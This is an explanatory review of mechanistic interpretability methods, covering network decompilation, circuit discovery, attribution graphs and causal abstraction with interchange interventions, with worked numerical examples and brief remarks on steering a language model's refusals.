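One of their networks reads strings of brackets nested at most four deep, with *a* for an opening bracket and *b* for a closing one. At each point it has to give every symbol that may come next. In everyday notation, the recovered program is:

```
freq    = average of token over all positions so far
score   = f(freq)
allowed = every symbol with a positive score
```

The variable `freq` holds the share of *a*, the share of *b* and the share of a start marker, which appears once at the beginning of every string. The function `f` is what remains of the network's MLP. Huang and colleagues fed it sample inputs and found these rules:

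- Another *a* is allowed if the share of *a* minus the share of *b* is less than four times the share of the start marker.
- A *b* is allowed if there are more *a*s than *b*s.
- The string may end if the numbers are equal.

With the start marker, the string *aab* has four tokens, so the shares are 0.5 for *a*, 0.25 for *b* and 0.25 for the marker. The difference between *a* and *b* is 0.25, which is less than 4 × 0.25 = 1, so another *a* is allowed. After *aaaa*, the shares are 0.8 for *a* and 0.2 for the marker. The difference is now 0.8, which is not less than 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so only *b* is allowed.

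Averaging normally loses the length of the string, and with it the number of open brackets. The start marker solves this because there is always exactly one, so dividing by its share turns shares back into counts. The same rule therefore works at any length. The network was trained only on strings of up to 50 symbols, but it got 98.3% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols entirely right.

Another program copies a list in which no token appears twice. At each position, it records the preceding token. It then finds the position whose preceding token is the one it has just written, and copies the token there. When copying 14, 23, 6, 9, for example, it writes 23, finds the position preceded by 23, and writes 6. The decompiler automatically recovered this mechanism, which interpretability researchers already knew from language models and call an induction head.

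### Which networks can researchers decompile?

The networks were small, with one, two or four layers and activations of 16 to 256 numbers per position. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

On eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and several kinds of copying, at least one network still worked on the longer inputs, and the researchers recovered a program for each task. On three others (copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and telling whether the number of 1s is even), no network generalised and none could be decompiled. The researchers also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Fourteen of these networks generalised, and the researchers decompiled nine of the fourteen but none of the three that did not generalise.

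Huang and colleagues conclude that networks which generalise to longer inputs often do so because they implement a short program. The recovered programs are good evidence for this. The researchers also suggest that networks which don't generalise probably have no short program to find, but the evidence for this is weaker. Six networks were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on long inputs. Three of the six decompiled when the program had to match the network only at the training lengths. So part of the difficulty was reproducing a network's erratic behaviour on inputs it couldn't handle.

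For five languages, a network generalised but the method failed to decompile it, which also suggests that the method misses programs. In all five, the network's behaviour changed too much without its original layer normalisation. One of the five languages was brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. It would be strange if depth three alone had no simple algorithm, so a failed decompilation is little evidence that a network has no readable program.

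The successes also depend on which networks the researchers selected. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best. When they trained ten networks for counting from different random starting points, only one generalised and only one decompiled. For finding the most frequent character, all ten decompiled. Their pruned graphs took seven different forms but gave the same program, since a program doesn't record which head or layer performs each operation.

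### What match accuracy certifies

A match accuracy of 90% means that the program and the network give the same output on nine in ten sampled inputs. Huang and colleagues call such programs "causally faithful" because the search for them involves intervening on the programs' parts, but match accuracy measures only whether the outputs agree.

Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. A program that computes b + c and then adds a would match the network's output 100% of the time, but anyone who used it to edit the network's intermediate value would get the wrong result. Interchange interventions, the main tool of causal abstraction, can detect this mismatch.

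The decompiled programs are probably better than this example suggests, because each starts as an exact translation of the weights, and the network's internal values can also be recovered from that translation. The later steps are less certain to preserve those values, because they remove paths, refit functions and simplify matrices, and they keep a change if the outputs still match.

It is also unclear how far the method extends. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short program, because its training data are too varied. They suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks, but have not yet tested this.

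### Circuit discovery

For language models, researchers have more often looked for circuits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 such edges. The aim is to find the smallest set of edges that preserves a given behaviour.

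Prompt pairs and a metric define the behaviour. In one task the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet". The metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the clean prompt minus the probability of verbs that don't.

To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on the clean prompt but feed corrupted values through every edge outside the circuit. The input to component v becomes

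Σ [ i_e z_u + (1 − i_e) z′_u ]

summed over all edges e that run from some component u to v. Here i_e is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, z_u is the current output of u, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model still prefers the plural verb.

The faithfulness score is (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's metric, b is the whole model's metric on clean prompts, and b′ is the whole model's metric on corrupted prompts. If the whole model gets 3 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted ones, a circuit that gets 2.4 scores 3.4 / 4 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits that score at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the model's edges.

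The direct way to find such a circuit is to corrupt one edge at a time and keep the edges that matter most. This takes a separate run for every edge, which is slow even for GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all the edges at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean values by the gradient of the loss.

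The shortcut fails where the loss is locally flat. Suppose an edge carries the value z = 2 on the clean prompt and z = 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is max(0, 1 − z). Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at z = 2 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over five blends of the two prompts. If z is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 in these blends, the gradient is −1 for the first two and 0 for the rest. The average is −0.4, so the estimated effect is 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1.

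They compared the methods on six tasks. For verb agreement, circuits from the plain gradient method preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, partly because the method missed edges that fed into the components it selected. Averaging the gradient fixed this. On a task where the model must identify which of two named people received something, circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8, while circuits from both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6 when those methods used the task's own metric.

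### What a faithful circuit leaves out

A high score certifies that the circuit preserves one behaviour, on one set of prompts, under one kind of ablation.

The corrupted prompt determines what the test can detect. Both "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" call for a verb. Any component that recognises this has nearly the same output on both prompts, so swapping one output for the other changes almost nothing, and the component can be left out of the circuit even though it still contributes to the model's answer. The circuit explains why the model chooses a plural verb over a singular one, but it doesn't include everything the model needs to produce a verb.

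Other researchers set the missing parts to zero or to an average. Zeros can break a model even when the ablated part is unimportant, because zero may be outside the range of values the rest of the model normally receives. Hanna and colleagues expected averages to give results similar to those of their own method. But Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method, so a score means little unless readers know which method produced it.

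Circuits can also score well while missing important parts. If one component raises the metric by 2 and another lowers it by 2, leaving out both doesn't change the score. On a task where the model names the category a thing belongs to, Hanna and colleagues found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges with one gradient method, but neither kind of circuit from real patching scored as high. They warn that the gradient circuit may have scored so well by leaving out heads that suppress the behaviour. Several different circuits can also reach the same score on one task.

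Even a complete circuit would be less informative than a program. Huang and colleagues point out that a circuit shows which connections matter but not what operation each component performs, and that it usually applies only to prompts of one form and length. For the copying network, a circuit would need connections from every position, because the token to copy could be anywhere. The program covers all positions with a single aggregate operation.

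### Self-repair

Ablation can also miss a connection that matters, because later layers may compensate for the ablated part. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues observed it and named it the Hydra effect.

Suppose the output is A + B, and component B computes max(0, 1 − A). Normally A = 1, so B = 0 and the whole output of 1 comes from A. If we set A to zero, B rises to 1 and the output is still 1. The ablation suggests that A has no effect on the output, although there is a real edge between them.

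A search that removes one whole component at a time would therefore give A a score of zero. Worse, a circuit containing only B would seem to preserve the behaviour, because B produces the full output when A is set to zero. But B contributes nothing when the model runs normally.

To find the edge from A to the output, a researcher has to remove A's contribution to the output while holding B at its normal value of 0. Corrupting only that edge does this, because B still receives A's normal value. The output then falls to 0, and that drop is A's direct effect. The ordinary ablation measured A's total effect, which also includes how later components respond. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour by deleting A needs to know the total effect, whereas the direct effect shows where the output normally comes from.

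McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form. In real models the compensation is usually partial, so ablation tends to make a component look less important than it normally is, but not irrelevant.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that do many unrelated jobs, and many single neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore replaces part of the model with something easier to interpret.

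They train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features and is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with as few active features as possible. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.

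A model that runs on the substitute gives the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To match the original more closely, they build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt they study. They add back the substitute's errors as fixed corrections and freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values on that prompt.

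The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on that prompt. The corrections would produce this match however bad the features were, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

Freezing has a useful consequence: the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is a fixed weight for that prompt. The input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. The researchers then prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output through all paths. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and the researchers group similar ones by hand.

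For the prompt "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, the graph shows parallel paths. One path works out the last digit. In it, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and together the paths give 95.

The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made the last-digit path collapse but left the size estimate intact, and the model answered 98. That answer seems to make sense because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the separation into paths than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

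### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs do not explain why the model attends where it does, because the attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Huang and colleagues recovered this same induction mechanism in full from their copying network.

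The fixed corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. One prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

A more readable graph can also be less accurate. When the model completes an analogy about Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate substitute for each layer shows a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses these into features at the first layer. This is much easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph has the wrong causal structure.

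### Do perturbations agree with the graph?

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested whether it also predicts what happens in the original. For pairs of features, they computed how strongly the first influences the second through all paths in the graph, then compared this with the effect of ablating the first feature on the activation of the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph puts the effects in exactly the right order.

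They also made the same perturbations in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became very inaccurate. These graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

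In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the method to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over several steps. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one step. They ablate features in the original model because, as they point out, an ablation in the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition. For each graph, they ablate the 30 most influential features one at a time and measure the effect on each of the other 29, which gives 870 pairs.

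The table compares the results, with the language model from Ameisen and colleagues in the first row. The tests are similar but not identical.

| Model | Type of feature the graph explains | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Language features | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Image features | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Text features | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Image features | 0.62 |
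| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Image features | 0.58 |

These correlations show that the graphs predict fairly well which perturbations will have larger effects. They don't measure whether the graphs predict the direction of an effect, because the influence scores ignore the sign of each edge. The correlation also varies widely between graphs, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features in FLUX.1 schnell.

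A graph can account for less of a feature's input and still predict the effects of perturbations better. In FLUX.1 schnell, other features supply 84% of the input in the graphs for text features but only 46% in the graphs for image features, where error nodes supply another 30%. Yet the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects is higher for image features.

Self-repair complicates these comparisons. In the example with A and B, the graph would correctly show that all of the output comes from A, but it would fail the test because ablating A would have no effect. By default the graphs include only active features, so B would be missing and a reader could not tell from the graph that the output would survive. Some of the disagreement between graphs and ablations may therefore come from compensation rather than false edges. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues hold attention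 patterns fixed during perturbations too, so those tests cannot reveal compensation that works by shifting attention.

### Do the graphs help researchers choose interventions?

The case studies test particular predictions, though often loosely. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb whole groups of features, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and check whether other features move in the expected direction.

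Mazur and colleagues' graphs suggest that image features depend mostly on the text prompt at the first of four steps and hardly at all by the last. If so, suppressing an object's text features should remove it from the image only when done early. In one of their sharper tests, they suppressed the text features for "cat" during the first two steps, and the cat disappeared from 72% of images. When they suppressed them during the last two steps, it disappeared from none of 36.

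They also compared graphs with simpler ways of choosing features. The model tends to draw a "white stop sign" in red. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and varied only how they chose the three. Over eight such prompts, the requested colour appeared in 36% of images without any intervention and in 56% when they suppressed the red feature alone. Adding three features chosen from the graph raised this to 82%. Adding the three that were most often active together with the red feature gave 77%, which was not significantly different statistically. The graph had a clearer advantage in avoiding damage. Its choices destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for co-activation. On FLUX.1 dev, with a vision-language model as the judge, the graph had a larger advantage in producing the requested colour. Among images that were red without intervention, it succeeded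 in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for co-activation.

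## The case for testing a proposed structure by matching interventions

A program decompiled from a network can match the network's outputs perfectly and still compute them by different steps. To test the steps, researchers who work on causal abstraction propose that some part of the network corresponds to a variable in a program, change both in the same way, and check whether the outputs still agree.

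### The addition example

In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network takes three numbers x, y and z and always outputs their sum. The hypothesis being tested is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at some internal site, and then adds z.

The network outputs 9 on the input [1, 3, 5] and 15 on [4, 5, 6]. The researcher records the activations at the site during the second run, then runs [1, 3, 5] again with the site overwritten by those activations. If the site holds the partial sum, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 3 = 4, and the network should output 9 + 5 = 14.

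This is an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. The input [1, 3, 5] is the base and [4, 5, 6] is the source. Other hypotheses about the site lead to other outputs:

| What the site holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| x + z | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 11 + 1 = 12 |
| x alone | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The final sum | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

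An output of 14 would rule out every row except the first. An output of 12 would leave two possibilities, but a second source, [4, 5, 7], would separate them, because the output would be 13 if the site holds y + z and 12 if it holds only x. So a researcher needs to test many pairs of inputs. If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the prediction is right for every pair, each intervention on the program's partial sum has an equivalent intervention on the site.

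### The commuting condition

The general form of this test is a single equation. Write N for the network, H for the program (the "high-level" model), and i for an intervention on the network. Run(N_i) is the complete set of values in the network after that intervention. The program describes the network if

τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the map ω covers. The equation uses two maps:

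- The state map τ translates a state of the network into a state of the program.
- The intervention map ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the program.

In the addition example, i feeds in [1, 3, 5] and overwrites the site with the activations from [4, 5, 6]. Its translation ω(i) sets the program's inputs to 1, 3 and 5 and its partial sum to 9. To compute the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention and then run the program. Both give a partial sum of 9 and an output of 14. Translating and running are said to commute because their order makes no difference.

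The state map is easy to write for inputs and outputs, since people already know what those stand for. For an internal site, the researcher builds the map from ordinary runs. For example, the researcher assigns the value 9 to the site's activations on [4, 5, 6], because 9 is the program's partial sum on that input.

Sometimes no such map exists. If the site holds only x, then [1, 3, 5] and [1, 7, 5] produce the same activations there, but their partial sums are 4 and 8. The same activations can't represent both sums, so the hypothesis is wrong about that site.

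The maps can be partial. In the usual setup, they don't translate activations that no input produces, and the equation doesn't constrain what the network does with them.

### Exact, constructive and approximate abstraction

In their general theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues call the program an exact transformation of the network if the equation always holds. This definition alone doesn't require each variable in the program to have its own place in the network.

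Constructive abstraction also requires each program variable to have its own set of network variables. No two sets overlap, and the value of each program variable depends only on its own set. Network variables outside these sets are ignored.

For example, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network with four binary inputs, a, b, c and d. The network answers yes if both pairs match (a = b and c = d) or if neither does. The proposed program checks whether a = b and whether c = d, then checks whether those two answers agree.

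The network's first hidden layer has four neurons, which compute max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d) and max(0, d − c). The later layers combine them into

| |a − b| − |c − d| | − 0.99 |a − b| − 0.99 |c − d|

and the network answers yes if the result is zero or less. When neither pair matches, for instance, the result is 0 − 1.98, so the answer is yes. When exactly one pair matches, it is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is no.

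Three steps turn this network into the program. The first ignores the neurons in the second hidden layer. The second groups the first two neurons of the first layer into one variable and the last two into another. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean "different", while (0, 0) means "same". This merge is safe because the later layers respond identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Geiger and colleagues prove that every constructive alignment breaks down into these three kinds of step.

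Trained networks seldom satisfy the equation exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of distance or similarity between two program states, a probability for each intervention, and a way of summarising the results, such as averaging them. In an example adapted from theirs, the program rounds two whole numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 17 and 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The program is off by ten whenever the last digits sum to ten or more. This happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5.

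Interchange-intervention accuracy is a special case. Each swap scores 1 if the network and the program give the same output and 0 if they don't, and the accuracy is the average score. The measure compares only outputs, while the exact condition compares every variable in the program. If the base and source are always the same input, swapping changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy.

An average error can hide rare failures. Geiger and colleagues note that an earlier definition used the largest error instead. The largest error seems better for someone who needs a guarantee about a dangerous behaviour.

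### An early test on a language model

The 2021 paper applied the method to natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper's sentence pairs are full of quantifiers and negation. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A logical procedure solves such problems by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step.

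Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks on this task. The one based on BERT, a 2018 language model, got 88% of a difficult test set right, while the other, an older design called an LSTM, got 46%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned to compare phrases as the logical procedure does.

They tested 13 simple programs, each with one intermediate variable, the relation between one pair of matching words or phrases. For each program they tried dozens of sites in BERT. At each site they swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, about a million swaps. No program matched on all the examples, so they looked for the largest set in which every swap had the predicted result and at least one swap changed the answer.

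The best result was for the program for the relation between the object noun phrases, such as "bread" and "stale bread". It matched BERT on a set of 383 examples at one site in the fourth layer. The largest sets for the other 12 programs had between 55 and 214 examples. The noun-phrase program matched the LSTM on only 7 examples.

The successful swaps are good evidence that BERT does something like the logical comparison on some sentences. But the researchers chose the 383 examples because the swaps worked on them, so we can't use the result to predict which new sentences BERT will treat this way. The result also doesn't identify the variable precisely, because a rival program whose variable also depended on the subject noun in one of the sentences matched on 372 examples.

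The study also compared swaps with probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. Probes recovered the relation between the noun phrases at nearly every site tested, but swaps changed the answer as predicted at only a few, so BERT did not use the information at most of the sites where it was present.

### Training a network to match a program

Researchers can also make a network fit the program. In interchange intervention training, they swap activations between two runs, treat the program's answer as the correct one, and adjust the network's weights to produce it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduce the method with a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden values are

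H₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

H₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

and it answers yes if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right. The proposed program keeps p at H₁ and q at H₂ and then combines them.

If the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 0, swapping H₁ gives the program p = 1 and q = 1, so it outputs yes. But the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs no. Swapping each of the two hidden values for each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests. The network fails six, so its interchange-intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

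That score is less impressive than it looks, because in 24 of the 32 tests the program predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged. Swapping values that the network never uses would score 75%. The network passes only four of the eight tests where the answer should change. A reported accuracy therefore means little unless readers know how often the program predicts a change.

One training update brings the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls to zero over all pairs, the program is an abstraction of the network. They also tested the method on three larger tasks. In one, the network is given four handwritten digits, and the digit in the top left determines which of the other three it should name. On all three tasks, networks trained this way generalised better and matched the program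 better than networks trained with data augmentation or on extra labels derived from the program.

*CAuSE* (2025) uses this kind of training on a model that explains a classifier's decisions in words. The model is trained to mirror the classifier's internal process as well as its outputs.

A high score after such training is evidence that the training worked, but not that ordinary training would have produced the same structure. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in both uses of causal abstraction the researcher supplies the structure, either to test it or to impose it.

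### Distributed alignment search

The early tests assumed that each program variable has its own neurons. But trained networks often spread several variables over the same neurons, so swapping a neuron's activation changes parts of several variables at once.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with another network for "p and q". Its hidden values are

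h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers no. A program that stores p at h₁ would answer yes.

But the pair (h₁, h₂) is (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating both runs back gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network outputs yes. So the network does represent the program's variables, but along rotated directions instead of in h₁ and h₂ separately.

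Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically:

1. Choose a site, such as one layer, and decide how many dimensions the program variable should occupy there.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the activations from both runs.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
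5. Compare the output with the program's answer, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then measure interchange-intervention accuracy, preferably on pairs that the search did not use.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied this method to a network trained to compare two pairs of objects, the same task as in the hand-built example. With a learned rotation, the program that checks each pair separately reached 100% accuracy. Looking for the same variables in separate groups of neurons, without a rotation, had not given an exact match.

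*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by also learning how many dimensions each variable needs. On a simple numerical reasoning problem, Alpaca matched a program with two yes-or-no variables, and the match survived changes to the inputs and instructions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used a version of the search to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year, and concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition.

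*Interpretability at Scale* points out that a search may fail even when the program is right, because the number of possible alignments grows exponentially with the size of the model. A researcher may also have to repeat the search at many sites. *PLOT* (2026) tries to reduce this work by matching the program's variables to the candidate sites where interventions have the most similar effects.

A successful search also warrants some caution, because it adjusts the rotation to make the program fit. Rotations are a fairly restricted family of maps, and researchers disagree about how much more freedom the search should have.

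### What a perfect match leaves open

The 2023 paper also describes a language model trained to judge entailment between sentences that differ in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The researchers proposed a program with a single variable for whether the first word entails the second, and again found an alignment with 100% accuracy. But they could split the aligned part of the network into two pieces, each of which identified one of the words. That part held the two words, and the network could still compute their relation later. No such split was possible in the network that compared pairs of objects, which had replaced the objects with a representation of whether they matched.

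The same thing can happen in the addition example if a site carries x and y side by side, not yet added. Swapping in 4 and 5 from the source gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, the same result as if the site held the partial sum. The site would pass all million tests. The program would correctly predict the effects of swaps at that site, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had already added the numbers there.

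A more detailed program can show whether the site keeps x separate from y. It does if a researcher can swap x alone and get 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

However, adding detail to the proposed structure helps only up to a point. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The score therefore has to be weighed against how much simpler the program is than the network.

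### The general theory

A swap in a rotated space changes several neurons, and their new values depend partly on their old ones. Strictly speaking, it isn't an ordinary intervention, which would set neurons to fixed values.

Geiger and colleagues' general theory, which they completed in 2025, covers such cases. It allows any operation that turns a network's old functions into new ones, but then picks out sets of operations that behave like ordinary interventions. They must meet two requirements:

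- If two operations target different variables, their order doesn't matter.
- If two operations target the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one.

Replacing single digits of a number is an example. Changing the tens digit of 472 to 9 gives 492, so the result depends on the old number. But changing the tens and units digits in either order gives the same result, and a second change to the tens digit overrides the first. We can therefore treat each digit as a separate variable. Flipping a binary value fails the second requirement, that a later change overrides an earlier one, because two flips restore the original value while one flip doesn't.

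The theory also shows how much other methods test. A method that compares only inputs and outputs tests a program with two variables, the input and the output. A circuit test adds a third variable for whether the researcher has cut off the rest of the network. Neither program has a variable for what a component represents.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree in this theory, and Geiger and colleagues don't settle on one measure. They argue that the choice should depend on the use. Safety may require a perfect match on some inputs, while a rough match will do on others. Large models have too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so accuracy is estimated from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides statistical guarantees for such estimates that hold no matter when the researcher stops testing.

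A program that matches a network imperfectly may still be worth accepting. We could always raise the score by writing the network's mistakes into the program as exceptions, but Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason not to. Suppose a network that compares objects treats one unequal pair as equal and then gives the wrong answer. The simple program lets us explain this as an error, in which the network misrepresents the pair. A program with that exception built in would match perfectly, but we could no longer use it to explain the wrong answer as an error. This seems a good reason to prefer the simple program for understanding the network, though an engineer who needs to know what the network will do on that pair still needs the exception.

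### Comparison with decompilation

Take a small network from the 2021 paper. It has three hidden neurons, which hold x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output simply copies the second neuron. Consider two programs:

```
Program A             Program B
s      = x + y        s      = x + y
output = s + z        output = x + y + z
```

The network and both programs give the same output on every input, so a decompiler's match accuracy would be 100% for either program. A probe would also find x + y in the first neuron and z in the third, which matches Program A.

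We now run the network on [1, 3, 5] but replace the first neuron's value with its value on [4, 5, 6]. Program A predicts 9 + 5 = 14. Program B predicts 9, because it never uses s. The network outputs 9, so Program A is wrong about that neuron.

Huang and colleagues would probably avoid this mistake, because the first neuron's weight to the output is zero and so their pruning would remove it.

Causal abstraction can also mislead here. No rotation of the three neurons makes Program A fit, but a more general linear map does, by replacing the second neuron's value with the difference between the second and the first. *Parasite Features* (2026) studies causal abstraction through spurious pathways. A later section discusses how general such maps may be.

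The table compares the two approaches, with Huang and colleagues' method as the example of decompilation.

| | Decompilation | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the variables | The network's weights, with one variable for each path that information takes | A program that the researcher proposes |
| Source of the edges | Discovered, by pruning connections that hardly affect the output | Proposed with the program, then tested |
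| Interventions tested | Replacing parts of the extracted program with constants | Swapping values between runs, in the network and the program alike |
| What a perfect score proves | The program and the network make the same predictions on the tested inputs | The program and the network give the same output after every tested swap |
| Claims about do() that follow | What the network will do if someone changes its input, within the tested range | What the network will do if someone swaps values at the aligned sites, within the tested range |

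Decompilation has the advantage when nobody has a good hypothesis, because Huang and colleagues' method can recover a program that no one had proposed. That program also has to account for the whole output, whereas a causal abstraction may have only one intermediate variable and leave the rest of the computation unexplained, as in the study of BERT. But a match under swaps is direct evidence about the network's internal steps. A researcher could combine the methods by decompiling a network to get a candidate program and then testing its variables with swaps.

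Even a perfect score on an interchange test, which swaps activations between inputs, covers only activations that some input produces. Engineers often control language models by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the activations, which can push them beyond what any input produces. Geiger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which part of a network has the same activations on every input. An interchange test there would find no effect, but steering might change the output a great deal. A successful interchange test gives an engineer a way to control the network, but successful steering doesn't show how the network normally reaches its answers.

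## The case that each causal claim needs its own kind of evidence

Steering can make a language model refuse more requests, but this doesn't show how the model normally decides to refuse, or that the same steering will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's defences). Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often present evidence for a modest claim, such as that steering changed refusals on the prompts tested, as if it supported a stronger one.

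### What a claim has to specify

They ask researchers to state three things:

- The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. "How much does the refusal rate change when we replace the activations at layer 12?" names an estimand. "Where does the model represent refusal?" doesn't, until someone decides what would count as an answer.
- The intervention class is the set of changes that define the quantity. Setting activations to zero and swapping in activations from another prompt are different interventions, and their effects can differ.
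- The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Telling them apart takes a magnet, because looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference.

A claim can go wrong because its evidence comes from too low a level of Pearl's hierarchy, as when a researcher uses a correlation to predict the effect of an edit. But evidence from the right level can also fit several answers. For example, Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that trains an autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under stated assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. Adding pairs in which only one of them changes would help,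 but adding more pairs of the same kind would not.

### The refusal example

The table gives their verdicts on three kinds of evidence about refusal.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Replacing the activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening here changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
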